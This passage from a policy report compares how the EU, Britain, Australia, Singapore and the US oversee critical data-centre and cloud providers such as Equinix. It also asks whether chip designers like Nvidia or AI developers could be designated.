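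A supplier has to pass every test to be designated, so Equinix's designation implies that, in at least one category of financial firm, at least 10% of the firms in the EU either lack an alternative to Equinix or would find it highly difficult to leave. This weakens the objection that any data centre can take over from another. But the evidence comes from finance, where customers want to be close to exchanges and to each other, so it is weak evidence of how easily a developer renting space for AI chips could move.

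### What the overseer can do

According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EBA is the lead overseer of all 19 companies. This is probably because banks hold such a large share of financial assets. For each company, the EBA is supported by a joint examination team with staff from the EU authorities, national financial regulators and cybersecurity authorities.

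Each year the EBA writes an oversight plan for each company, which has 15 days to comment on how the draft would affect its customers outside finance. A colocation building may house a hospital's servers next to a bank's, so shutting off part of the cooling for a test could affect both.

DORA (text on EUR-Lex) lets the EBA examine a provider's physical security, continuity plans, governance, testing, and how it reports incidents to customers. The EBA could ask Equinix how soon its tenants would hear about a cooling fault, information that CME lacked when it decided not to use its backup site.

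The EBA can ask a company for documents by simple request or by formal decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. It must comply with a formal decision or face a penalty. The EBA can also open an investigation, summon the company's representatives to give explanations, and inspect its offices and data centres.

Penalties accrue daily for up to six months, at no more than 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover. A company with annual turnover of €5 billion would pay at most about €137,000 a day, or €25 million over six months. That total is 0.5% of its annual turnover, an eighth of the highest percentage in the British Bill. Designated companies also pay oversight fees, which the authorities planned to start collecting in 2026.

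### What it cannot order

The EBA can recommend that Equinix install another chiller, replace a contractor or spread its customers over more buildings, but it cannot order these changes. Penalties apply when a company withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation, but not when it reports that it has not followed one.

Regulators have more power over a provider's customers than over the provider itself. They can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of a designated provider, according to the law firm TLT's briefing *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Losing hundreds of banks would cost a colocation company far more than €25 million.

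But this threat is hard to carry out, because the EU designates companies that customers cannot easily leave. If regulators told banks to move out of Equinix's buildings within a month, the banks would have to find space, power and network connections elsewhere, and might suffer the interruption the regulators wanted to prevent. The threat is more believable if it covers only one service, one building or new contracts.

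Recommendations may still work without being binding. Banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers, and the European Central Bank (ECB) plans to tell them about risks that the overseer finds, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. A bank that knew of a serious weakness and did nothing would have to explain itself to its supervisor. The supervisor's questions would lead hundreds of customers to press the provider at once.

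This could help banks that have little bargaining power. DORA requires them to include about twenty clauses in their technology contracts, and Alliancy reports that they struggle to negotiate these with the largest suppliers, particularly American ones. The banks have asked the European Commission for standard clauses.

The EBA has weaker powers outside the EU, where it can inspect a site only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object. If it cannot inspect the site, it must rely on the documents it has and take the lack of an inspection into account in its recommendations. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud providers.

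These doubts apply less to Equinix than to AWS. European inspectors can reach all of Equinix's European buildings and their cooling and power supplies. AWS's European services, however, may depend on software that its engineers write and run in the United States. An inspector who visited only AWS's buildings in Frankfurt would have had little chance of finding the flaw behind the Virginia outage.

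### The first year of oversight

Equinix welcomed its designation. Writing for the company in *What Does Equinix's DORA CTPP Designation Mean for Financial Services?*, Owen and Mountstephens (2026) say that it had expected to be regulated because of its important role in finance. They explain that it was designated because its financial customers identified its services as supporting critical functions. They also use the designation to sell those services, telling banks that they would be choosing a supplier under the same scrutiny as themselves, but concede that designation does not in itself show that Equinix complies with DORA. Google Cloud also welcomed its designation, which Manfra and Brady (2025), in *A new era*, call "a significant milestone".

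A technology supplier that regulators have not designated can pay €50,000 to apply for designation, and regulators must reply within six months, according to the EBA's *DORA oversight* page. They judge applicants by the same criteria as other suppliers, so paying the fee does not guarantee designation. The option suggests that the EU expected some suppliers to value the status more than they feared the inspections, which may be true of large companies with large legal teams. A smaller colocation provider might lose bank customers to Equinix because it lacked the status, yet be too small to qualify for it.

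Orange, the French telecommunications company, has given the most detailed public account of an examination. The examination had lasted a year when Alliancy reported on it, and Orange did not expect the result before February 2027. Séverine Zerbib, a legal director at Orange's business division, said the examiners had needed time to understand how the company worked. Orange assembled a team of security, technical and legal experts and hired outside law firms. It reduced about thirty points of concern to nine by improving its governance, record-keeping and procedures.

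These numbers come from Orange, and a point of concern could be anything from a missing document to a serious weakness. The changes Zerbib describes might help Orange respond better in an emergency but would not necessarily make its equipment fail less often. She also said the examiners expected the whole company to comply, not just the division that serves businesses. The EU authorities' own guide suggests a narrower approach, limiting oversight to technology services for financial firms. Regulators have already renewed Orange's designation for 2027, and Zerbib hopes the next audit will take three to five months.

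The EBA does not appear to have announced any penalties, though DORA would normally require it to publish them. There is also no public record of recommendations to Equinix or InterXion. It is too soon to judge whether oversight has made any of the 19 companies more reliable. Google Cloud had an outage in October 2026 that affected several European financial firms for hours, and Microsoft had one in November that lasted 24 hours, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Both companies had been under oversight for about a year.

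Regulators now have better information about failures. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with a failure at a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. Only about 10% of the incidents involved cyber security, so a rule limited to cyber incidents, like the one CISA has drafted, would have missed the rest.

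The incident count may be too high. The French Banking Federation told Alliancy that firms should not have had to report 30% to 40% of the incidents, partly because each regional bank in a mutual group reports separately. Counting regional banks separately could also distort the designation tests. If the registers do this, a supplier to one large mutual group could reach the 10% threshold more easily than a supplier to several giant banks.

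In 2027 the European Commission will ask the three authorities for advice on revising DORA, including the designation criteria. The ECB plans to review banks' dependence on cloud providers between 2027 and 2029, focusing on whether banks could keep critical functions going without a supplier.

### Why Nvidia is unlikely to qualify

Banks seldom buy computing services from a chip designer. A bank that uses AI usually rents it from a cloud provider or an AI developer, or buys software that contains it. A bank that wants its own machines often gets them from a server maker such as Dell. Nvidia may therefore appear in few registers, even if many banks use its chips.

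DORA might cover Nvidia in one way, through its definition of a technology service, which includes technical support that a hardware maker provides through software or firmware updates. A bank that owned Nvidia servers and received updates from Nvidia could arguably list it as a supplier. But to pass the tests, Nvidia would need at least 10% of the firms in some category to run critical functions on machines it supported this way. Few financial firms are likely to do so while they can rent the same computing.

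Nvidia's role as a supplier to the cloud companies is more relevant. Regulators can designate subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, and Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), another law-firm briefing, notes that checks on subcontracting may reach companies further down the chain. But a cloud provider that buys a processor is buying a product, and it is debatable whether later updates make Nvidia a subcontractor for a bank's critical functions.

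The EBA could reduce the risk from Nvidia without designating it. It can issue recommendations on how a provider installs patches and updates, so it could advise AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to test each new Nvidia driver on a few machines first. This would protect banks from many faulty updates, but the EBA would have no authority over the systems in which Nvidia prepares its updates.

AI developers are much more likely than chip designers to join the list. Marc Andries, who directs DORA oversight for the three authorities, said in December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. CNA reported that Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company on the list "sooner rather than later". Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the authorities have set no timetable.

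To be designated, an AI developer would still have to support critical functions. Banks now use AI for research, writing software and dealing with customers, and could often manage without it for a day or two. Regulators would see from the registers when banks began to use the same model for payments or detecting fraud.

### NIS2 and Britain's regime for finance

The NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, covers far more data centres than DORA. Its duties apply to companies that provide data-centre services if they have at least 50 staff, or if their turnover and assets both exceed €10 million, whoever their customers are. A regional colocation provider that serves factories and hospitals would therefore come under NIS2 but not under DORA's oversight.

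NIS2 covers most operators based on their type and company size, whereas the British Bill uses a building's power capacity. Neither company size nor power capacity shows what would happen to customers if a site failed. NIS2 partly addresses this by letting EU countries also cover smaller companies whose disruption would seriously affect public safety or create systemic risk.

In the EU, Equinix is subject to both DORA and NIS2. *DORA designation and oversight of critical third party service providers*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, describes oversight under DORA as complementary to NIS2. The EBA must take NIS2 into account and consult the NIS2 authorities where necessary, so that a company does not face two sets of technical demands for the same risk. This arrangement resembles the shared supervision that could answer Microsoft's complaint about the British Bill.

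Britain has a parallel regime for critical third parties in finance, separate from the Bill. The Bank of England warned in 2021 that financial firms' growing reliance on a few cloud providers could threaten stability, according to HM Treasury (2024), and Parliament created the regime in 2023. The Treasury decides whom to designate. Its first four choices, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under oversight on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and the Treasury can designate any number of companies, according to its *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). The EU and British authorities agreed in January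 2026 to cooperate, and all four companies are also on the EU's list. Equinix and Digital Realty are not on the British list. The Treasury may add more companies, but it has not said whether it considers colocation providers less important than cloud companies or simply chose to start with the cloud.

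## Australia and Singapore: ownership rules, licences and government intervention

Australia and Singapore have given themselves more power over data centres than European regulators, who can inspect Equinix's buildings and recommend changes but cannot order them. In a serious incident, the Australian government can tell a data-centre operator what to do and, as a last resort, send its own cyber specialists into the operator's systems. Singapore will soon require large data centres to hold a licence, which a regulator can suspend or revoke. Both countries also track who owns these companies. Neither wrote its rules with chip designers such as Nvidia in mind.

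### How Australia decides which data centres are critical

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 originally covered electricity, gas, water and ports. Amendments in 2021 extended it to 11 sectors, including data storage and processing. In that sector, a commercial provider's asset is critical, whatever its size, if its main use is to serve government bodies, or to store or process "business critical data" for companies that run other critical assets, such as power stations and major hospitals. These data include personal information about at least 20,000 people and anything the customer needs to run its asset. The definition also requires the provider to know about this use, so the Act requires the customers to tell it.

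A small building that keeps records for several hospitals can therefore qualify, although it would fall below the British and Singaporean thresholds. A huge site that only trains models for an AI developer might not qualify, which seems right if losing it would mainly cause delay.

The definition works less well for a colocation building with fifty tenants. If a power company rents one rack and retailers fill the rest, the operator could argue that the building mainly serves other customers. Officials could reply that the Act's broad definition of an asset includes a single system or computer, but that would make only the rack critical, not the building whose cooling it depends on.

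Companies work out for themselves whether they meet the published definition, but the home affairs minister can also privately declare an asset critical if publicity would create a security risk. The minister can also declare the most important assets to be "systems of national significance", after considering how much harm their loss would cause and how far other critical assets depend on them. The owner has 28 days to comment. The government had declared 168 of these systems by 2023, including some in data storage and processing, but it does not name them.

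This tier is Australia's nearest equivalent to the US list of systemically important entities but, unlike that list, it imposes legal duties. The Department of Home Affairs can require the owner to write an incident response plan, hold cyber exercises, test for weaknesses and report on how its systems are running. If the owner cannot produce those reports, the department can require it to install government software that sends the information automatically.

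### Ownership and foreign buyers in Australia

Australia keeps a confidential register of critical assets and their owners. Investors who hold at least 10% of an asset, or who hold less but can influence it, must report their stake and say who controls them. Owners and operators have 30 days to report most changes. The register helps officials find out who can appoint a data centre's directors when it is owned through several layers of investment funds.

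Designation also affects who can buy a data centre. Under Australia's foreign-investment law, a foreign investor generally needs the Treasurer's approval before buying 10% or more of a business that owns or operates a critical asset, whatever the price. The Treasurer can block the purchase or attach conditions, for example on where the company keeps data. A seller may therefore have fewer bidders and wait longer to complete a sale.

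Australia did not yet have such controls when Chinese investors bought almost half of the parent company of Global Switch, which ran a large data centre in Sydney. The Department of Defence decided in 2017 to move its data out, but the move was slow and the government had to pay for it.

The stricter rules have not kept large foreign investors away. In 2024 a group led by the American investment firm Blackstone bought AirTrunk, an Australian data-centre company, for more than A$24 billion after obtaining approval. One sale is weak evidence about investors who never bid, but it suggests that screening does not necessarily make data centres hard to sell.

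### When the Australian government can step in

Operators of critical data centres must have a written programme for managing risks from cyberattacks, staff, suppliers, physical intrusion and natural hazards. Their boards must approve an annual report on it. They must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact on the data centre, or within 72 hours if the impact is smaller. At 2025 rates, the maximum penalty for a company without a risk programme was about A$330,000, which a large operator could easily afford.

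The emergency powers are much stronger. If an incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or security, and no existing regulatory system offers an effective response, the minister can authorise three kinds of action:

- The government can demand information from the company.
- It can order the company to act, if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself.
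- It can ask the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, to step in. The prime minister and the defence minister must agree, and an order to the company must be unlikely to work.

Each authorisation lasts up to 20 days. Ignoring an order to act can lead to two years in prison. If hackers took over the cooling controls at a large colocation site, for example, the government could order the operator to disconnect the controls. If the operator could not do so, ASD's staff could enter the building, remove software and unplug machines. In 2024 Parliament extended the first two powers to incidents of any kind, so an order could also follow a flood or a power failure. ASD can still step in only for cyber incidents.

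The government must report each year how many authorisations the minister has given. It does not appear to have used the power to intervene.

Technology companies objected strongly to this power before Parliament passed it in 2021. Microsoft warned that officials could do damage if they directed a response without fully understanding the situation or the technology, and AWS wanted clearer limits on when officials could act. Recent failures support these concerns. AWS's engineers ended part of the Virginia outage by turning off an automatic safeguard, which an outsider might well have thought reckless. At CME's data centre, even the people responsible for the site made its cooling worse at first.

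The government replied that it would step in only when a company could not or would not act. Rachel Noble, then head of ASD, told Parliament's intelligence committee about a company that would not. ASD learned from the media that a well-known company was under attack. The company brought in lawyers and was slow to share information, and two weeks later ASD could still offer only general advice. Within three months attackers had brought the company's network down again.

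Noble's example supports the power to demand information more than the power to take over. ASD's main difficulty was not knowing what was happening inside the network. With that information, it could have advised the company's own engineers, who would still have been the safest people to make the changes. Intervention makes more sense when an operator has lost its key staff, or when hackers control the accounts those staff need.

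### The outages behind Singapore's law

A failure at one colocation data centre can affect several important customers at once, as happened in Singapore in October 2023, when the cooling failed at an Equinix site and disrupted services at two large banks, DBS and Citibank. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, reports that the disruption lasted more than 12 hours and that 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. The failure began when a contractor sent the wrong signal to the cooling valves during a planned upgrade. Both banks had backup sites, but technical problems kept them from fully recovering there.

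A mistake in one building interrupted services at two banks, and neither bank could have prevented the mistake. That makes the outage better evidence for designating Equinix than the CME halt. The banks were partly at fault for the disruption, because working backups would have kept most of their services running.

MDDI describes two other failures. In February 2023 a power surge tripped a data centre's cooling systems and interrupted cloud services that government bodies used. In September 2024 a fire at a Digital Realty building affected cloud services used by online shops and other platforms. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act did not address failures like these, and official guidance on them was voluntary. Tan Kiat How, the minister in charge of the new law, told Parliament that voluntary measures could not produce consistent results, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives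 businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026).

### Which data centres need a licence

Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) creates two licences, one for security and resilience and the other mainly for energy use. Parliament passed it on 7 October 2026 with support from all parties.

A data centre needs the security licence if it can supply at least 10 MW to its computers and serves outside customers, either as a colocation site or as part of a cloud service. A cloud provider also needs the licence for any service that earned an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over the previous three years. The energy licence applies from 3 MW and also covers most data centres that companies run for their own use.

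About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres, or roughly 47, will need the security licence, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback* instead applies the two-thirds figure to the two licences together. The first account is more likely because the same newspaper later reported, in *Upgrade or retire?*, that about 70 sites would have to meet the energy rules.

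The cloud licence covers companies that rent out computing or a platform for building software, but not those that sell finished software. A chatbot would therefore probably fall outside it, even if hospitals came to depend on the chatbot. The data centre where the chatbot ran and the cloud company that supplied the computing could still need licences.

The minister has yet to set a start date for the law. The Business Times expects it to take effect in 2027, and The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* reported that operators would need licences by mid-2027. Existing operators will have six months after the law takes effect to apply, and those that do can keep operating until they receive a decision.

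### Duties, fines and emergency orders in Singapore

Holders of the security licence must protect their sites against intruders and hackers, make interruptions less likely, and have plans for restoring service. They must also report cyber incidents and other disruptions to the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA has not yet written the detailed standards and reporting deadlines. It plans separate codes for cloud and colocation sites, according to MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026).

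IMDA can order an operator to warn users in Singapore about a cyber threat and tell them how to protect themselves. It cannot use this power to order warnings about a cooling fault. Tan said that operators might in future have to notify users of cyber disruptions (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*).

For most breaches, the maximum fine is S$1 million or 10% of the operator's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Britain's proposed maximum of 4% applies to worldwide turnover, so it could be much larger for a multinational. A company that made 5% of its sales in Singapore would face a maximum there of 0.5% of its worldwide turnover.

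The maximum fine for disobeying a written direction from IMDA is S$100,000. An operator might rather pay this than install an expensive backup cooling system, so IMDA would have to rely on threatening the operator's licence. But suspending the licence of a site like the Equinix building could cause the same disruption as a cooling failure. IMDA has less drastic options, such as shortening the security licence or adding conditions to it.

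Operators also have little chance of overturning IMDA's decisions through the statutory appeal process. They can ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister, whose decision is final, but they must normally comply while they wait. They also need IMDA's consent to give up a licence and must normally give six months' notice.

The minister can order any person or organisation to help protect a major data-centre or cloud service from a serious and imminent threat. The order can require technical information, including live data from computers, and it overrides contracts and most other legal duties. Refusing without a reasonable excuse can lead to a fine of S$50,000, up to 10 years in prison, or both. A company that complies in good faith has protection from lawsuits.

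This power has fewer safeguards than the Australian one. The minister does not have to show that the company is unwilling or unable to act, get another minister's agreement or set an end date. Emergency orders are also not on the list of decisions that a company can appeal. The power could reach a chip designer that has not been designated. If a flaw in Nvidia's drivers threatened Singapore's cloud services, the minister could order Nvidia to explain how the drivers work, though enforcing that order in California would be difficult.

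Singapore's emergency power follows a similar one in the Cybersecurity Act. In its account of the consultation, MDDI mentions comments on enforcement powers but does not say whether companies repeated the objection Microsoft made in Australia.

### Energy rules and the cost of compliance

The energy licence uses a measure called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total power a data centre uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. A perfect score is 1. The telecommunications company Singtel says it could lower the PUE of one of its data centres from 1.4 to 1.3, according to The Business Times. At a site that supplies 10 MW to its computers, that change would reduce total power use from 14 MW to 13 MW.

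IMDA has not yet set a maximum PUE for existing sites. It required 1.3 or better from the operators who won permission to build in 2023, and 1.25 from those it selected in August 2026. Around 90% of Singapore's capacity predates those competitions, so applying an equally strict limit to existing sites could be expensive.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost. The MP Sharael Taha asked whether the government had worked out the cost per megawatt. Tan replied that cost mattered but that Singapore did not compete on cheap land or electricity, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, which reports no figure. Mayank Srivastava, who runs the data-centre company BDx, expects "only incremental cost". Analysts told The Business Times that it was too soon to assume this would be true everywhere, because the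 standards were unfinished and some old buildings would be hard to convert.

Equinix operates six data centres in Singapore and says that some of the older ones need more investment to come closer to the requirements. Its local head, Leong Yee May, compared upgrading a live site to changing a plane's wheels in flight. The 2023 failure began during a cooling upgrade, which supports her comparison. A tight deadline for saving energy could therefore cause the kind of outage that the security licence is meant to prevent. The government has promised time for the transition but has not said how much.

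Customers will probably bear part of the cost. Pritesh Swamy of the property firm Cushman & Wakefield expects owners to recover their costs when leases are renewed or new customers arrive. Banks and cloud companies that value a site's connections would find it hard to leave over a modest price increase. Taxpayers will bear some of the cost of supervision, though licence fees may cover part of it.

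### Promises in exchange for scarce capacity

Singapore can demand more from data-centre companies because it controls how much they can build. It stopped approving new sites for three years, until 2022, and has since made companies compete for limited capacity. More than 20 applicants entered the latest competition, CNA reports, and in August 2026 four of them won a total of 200 MW.

Applicants can improve their chances by promising investment, jobs, research or cleaner energy. Under the new law, IMDA can turn these promises into licence conditions. If a company breaks them, IMDA can fine it, up to the same maximum of 10% of turnover. It can also reduce the power that the data centre may supply to its computers. In disputes over economic promises, it must consider the opinion of the Economic Development Board, the agency that attracts investment. MDDI says these conditions generally will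 not apply to existing data centres.

Equinix's newest site, SG6, shows the kind of benefits Singapore wants. The company has invested US$290 million in the 20 MW building, which opened in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore’s first data centre under stricter green rules is open*. Equinix won the capacity in a competition judged on economic value as well as sustainability. SG6 will house a research centre with the National University of Singapore, due to open in 2027. If a future applicant promised a similar centre and then cancelled it, IMDA could act even if the data centre worked perfectly.

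That is a reasonable way to hold companies to an agreement, but it is industrial policy and has little to do with preventing outages. The two aims could also conflict, because Singapore wants the most economic value from each megawatt and customers who need a backup need some capacity to be left idle.

### Industry's other objections in Singapore

Data-centre operators must tell IMDA within seven days of learning that an investor has reached or fallen below 5% of their shares or votes. Some companies asked for a higher threshold because pension funds and other passive investors rarely influence how a data centre operates. The government kept 5%, which it also uses for banks and electricity companies, but promised simpler reporting when control does not really change.

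This is a duty to report, so the investor does not need IMDA's approval. IMDA does have to approve any transfer of a licence to another company, and it can refuse to grant or renew a licence on national security grounds. But if a buyer acquired the operator's shares, the operator would keep its licence, and IMDA might have to wait for a renewal or find other grounds to act. Australia's foreign-investment review is stronger because the government can block a purchase before it happens.

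Colocation companies also objected to taking responsibility for machines they do not own. The government agreed that the security rules would not cover customers' equipment outside the operator's control. The law lets IMDA set energy standards for that equipment, but the government will not do so at first. If it later does, an operator such as Equinix might have to refuse inefficient servers, and chip designers would have another reason to reduce their products' power use.

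The government also tried to prevent duplicate reporting. Where the new law and the Cybersecurity Act require similar incident reports, an operator will send a single report to IMDA, which will share it with the cyber agency.

### Control, cost and expertise compared

| | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for data centres | Serves government or other critical infrastructure | 10 MW for security; 3 MW for energy |
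| Ownership | Register of stakes of 10% or more; approval for foreign buyers | Report within seven days when a stake crosses 5% |
| Incidents that operators must report | Cyber incidents | Cyber incidents and service disruptions |
| Emergency powers | Orders to the company; ASD steps in as a last resort | Orders from the minister to any person or organisation |
| Maximum fine for poor risk management | About A$330,000 | S$1 million or 10% of local turnover, whichever is higher |

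Owners in both countries keep their data centres and the profits, but lose some control over how the centres are run. In Australia they also have less choice over whom they can sell to. In Singapore they need a regulator's permission to stay in business, and some will have to keep promises about jobs and research for as long as their licences require. Operators pay most of the direct costs and can pass some on to tenants, who may get fewer outages in return.

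The two governments need different kinds of expertise. Australia must know who ultimately controls a company and which customers depend on it. ASD's staff must also know how to work safely inside a system they may never have seen before, because a wrong decision could turn a fault in one part of a data centre into a complete shutdown. The exercises and reports that Australia can require from systems of national significance would help staff prepare, but only if ASD sees them before an emergency.

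Singapore's regulator needs engineers who can judge cooling and power systems as well as cyber defences, and economists who can tell whether a company has kept its promises. It oversees only about 70 sites, all in one city. A US regulator with the same duties would find it much harder to know each site well, because it would have far more of them, spread across a continent.

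## The financial precedent: designating MetLife and other firms as systemically important

In 2013 and 2014 the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal regulators, designated four non-bank firms as systemically important: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm. All four had lost that status by October 2018. The council can separately designate systems that clear and settle financial transactions, and the ones it designated have kept their status. Equinix's best-connected data centres resemble those systems more than they resemble an insurer, but Nvidia does not fit either model well.

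### How the council chose firms

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 because trouble at non-bank financial firms had helped spread the 2008 crisis. The council can place such a firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which then sets rules on how much the firm borrows, how much ready cash it holds and how it would be wound up. To do so, the council must find either that "material financial distress" at the firm could threaten US financial stability, or that the firm's size, activities or connections could. It designated four firms (AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife), all on the first ground.

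The law lists ten factors for the council to weigh, including the firm's debts, its dealings with other large firms and how closely other agencies already regulate it. In 2012 guidance, the council sorted these into six categories. It used size, interconnectedness and substitutability to assess how much damage a firm's distress would do, and borrowing, the risk of running out of cash and existing regulation to assess how vulnerable the firm was to distress.

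In its account of GE Capital, FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) also sets out three ways a firm's distress could spread. Lenders and trading partners could lose money, a hurried sale of assets could push down prices for everyone, or customers could lose a critical service that had no ready substitute. The third is the closest to a data-centre failure, but the council treated it as a secondary concern for AIG and GE Capital and did not rely on it for MetLife. The council therefore has little experience of designating firms primarily for providing a service that customers need every day.

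The process was slow. The council first screened firms by their financial figures, then studied the most important ones using information regulators already had. It told MetLife it was under review only when the in-depth stage began, in July 2013. Over the next 17 months, its staff met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. A government that wanted to designate several hundred infrastructure companies could not study each this closely without a much larger staff.

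### How the four firms lost the status

| Firm | Designated | What changed | How the status ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | Assets fell by more than half | Council released it in June 2016 |
| AIG | July 2013 | Shrank by about 10% | Council released it in September 2017 |
| Prudential | September 2013 | Assets grew by 17% | Council released it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | Shrank by nearly 20% after separating its US retail business | Court overturned the designation in March 2016 |

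GE Capital changed the most. In 2013 it was the largest issuer of US commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, with $43 billion outstanding. Many of its lenders were money market funds, whose investors might have rushed to withdraw their cash if GE Capital had failed to pay. The company also lent to 57 million American consumers and more than 200,000 small businesses.

GE Capital sold or spun off about $272 billion of assets, including its US consumer lending business, which became Synchrony. It cut its short-term funding from $98 billion to $14 billion and its commercial paper to $5 billion. Money market funds held none of that commercial paper at the end of 2015. GE guaranteed most of the remaining debt. The council voted unanimously to release GE Capital less than three years after designating it.

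It is less clear how much of this was due to designation. Kress says in *The Last SIFI* that GE Capital, AIG and MetLife sold businesses and took fewer risks to escape the status. GE gave other reasons for selling: large lenders that relied on short-term funding faced a harder market, buyers were paying good prices, and GE wanted a finance arm that served its industrial businesses. Designation probably strengthened the case for selling, but GE might have sold much of GE Capital anyway.

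AIG also sold businesses, including a leading mortgage insurer. According to FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis*, the council concluded that if AIG failed, companies that lost certain kinds of cover could keep operating while they found another insurer. Data-centre tenants whose servers lose cooling do not have that time. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) reports that the council released AIG by six votes to three. Council members disagreed about whether the vote was legal, according to Fox Business' *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight*.

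Prudential lost its designation without shrinking, and its holdings of derivatives grew by 37% while it was designated. The council removed the designation after revising its estimate of how many customers would cash in their policies in a crisis. Kress argues that the removal was illegal because the council's procedures called for it to focus on changes at the company or in its markets. Kress also argues that Prudential had simply waited for a friendlier administration. A data-centre company that disliked its designation could also wait for a change of government.

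### The MetLife ruling

MetLife sued, and in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), a federal judge in Washington found that the council had made three mistakes.

The council designated MetLife without assessing how likely the company was to fall into financial distress. Its guidance had said it would examine a firm's vulnerability, but it used all six of the guidance's categories to measure the damage that MetLife's distress would do. An agency may change its approach if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but the council insisted that it had changed nothing.

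The Financial Stability Oversight Council also had not shown that the damage would be severe enough to justify designation. It added up what other firms had at stake, including $30.6 billion in one type of security, but did not estimate how much they would lose. Judge Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The council refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral that would have protected MetLife's trading partners.

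Finally, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that environmental regulators must consider cost when deciding whether a rule is "appropriate", and Collyer applied similar reasoning to the council. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to fail, and the council never answered that argument.

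The council's supporters had reasonable replies. Better Markets (2015), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argued that Congress had chosen not to require a cost-benefit analysis. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group, defended the council's focus on what MetLife's distress would do rather than how likely that distress was. That approach suits rare disasters, whose probability is very hard to estimate. The council appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under President Trump, so no higher court ruled on the dispute.

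### What Nvidia or Equinix could argue

The council could not designate either company as a non-bank financial firm, because at least 85% of such a firm's revenue or assets must come from or relate to financial activities, so any challenge would concern infrastructure law. There might be little to challenge at present, because NSM-22 and the 2013 executive order create no rights that a company can enforce, and being on CISA's list imposes few burdens. If Congress attached real duties to the status, perhaps with a right of appeal like the one Langevin proposed, a company could draw several arguments from the MetLife ruling.

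Nvidia could argue that its market share shows how many customers are exposed, not how much harm they would suffer. CISA would need to estimate which services would stop after a bad driver update, allowing for operators that tested it first or quickly reverted to an older version. Those precautions are the equivalent of MetLife's collateral. No such estimate appears to exist, and one would require the missing evidence on how long hospitals, banks and utilities can manage without AI.

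Equinix could make a similar argument about backup sites. CISA could respond with good evidence from Singapore's 2023 outage, when two banks could not fully recover at their backup sites. Equinix could also argue that expensive duties would raise its rents and drive tenants to cheaper, less secure buildings outside the regime. That argument would be strong if CISA designated Equinix but not its close rivals.

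The argument about likelihood would be weaker than it was for MetLife, because the US definition of critical infrastructure depends on the consequences of losing an asset, and CISA does not appear to have published guidance promising to assess each company's vulnerability. But courts expect an agency to explain its decisions, which is difficult if its criteria are vague and some of its evidence is classified. In 2024 the Supreme Court also stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, which would give a company a better chance of disputing what "infrastructure" means.

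Financial distress is also a poor measure of danger in this industry. A bankrupt colocation company could keep its cooling running while a court sold the business, and Nvidia could be highly profitable on the day its updates disabled customers' machines. Officials would have to assess how likely technical failures and attacks are, and a company's accounts are little help with that.

### Payment and clearing systems

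The Dodd-Frank Act also lets the council designate financial market utilities, the systems through which financial firms pay one another and complete trades. A clearing house, for example, stands between buyers and sellers so that a trade goes through even if one side defaults. The council considers the value of the transactions a utility handles, how much it could lose if the firms it deals with failed to pay, its links with other utilities, and the effect a disruption would have on markets. Regulators can inspect a designated utility, set risk-management standards for it and enforce them.

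There were eight designated utilities in 2019, according to the Office of Rep. Nydia Velázquez's *Velázquez, Porter Urge FSOC to Oversee Tech Giants* (2019). One is CME's clearing house, and its designation did not prevent the 2025 trading halt.

GE Capital became less systemically important by selling its loans to other firms, which could serve the same borrowers. These utilities cannot easily do the same. A clearing house is useful because so many firms use the same one, and it could become less important only by giving up much of its business. If its owners sold it, it would be just as critical under the buyer.

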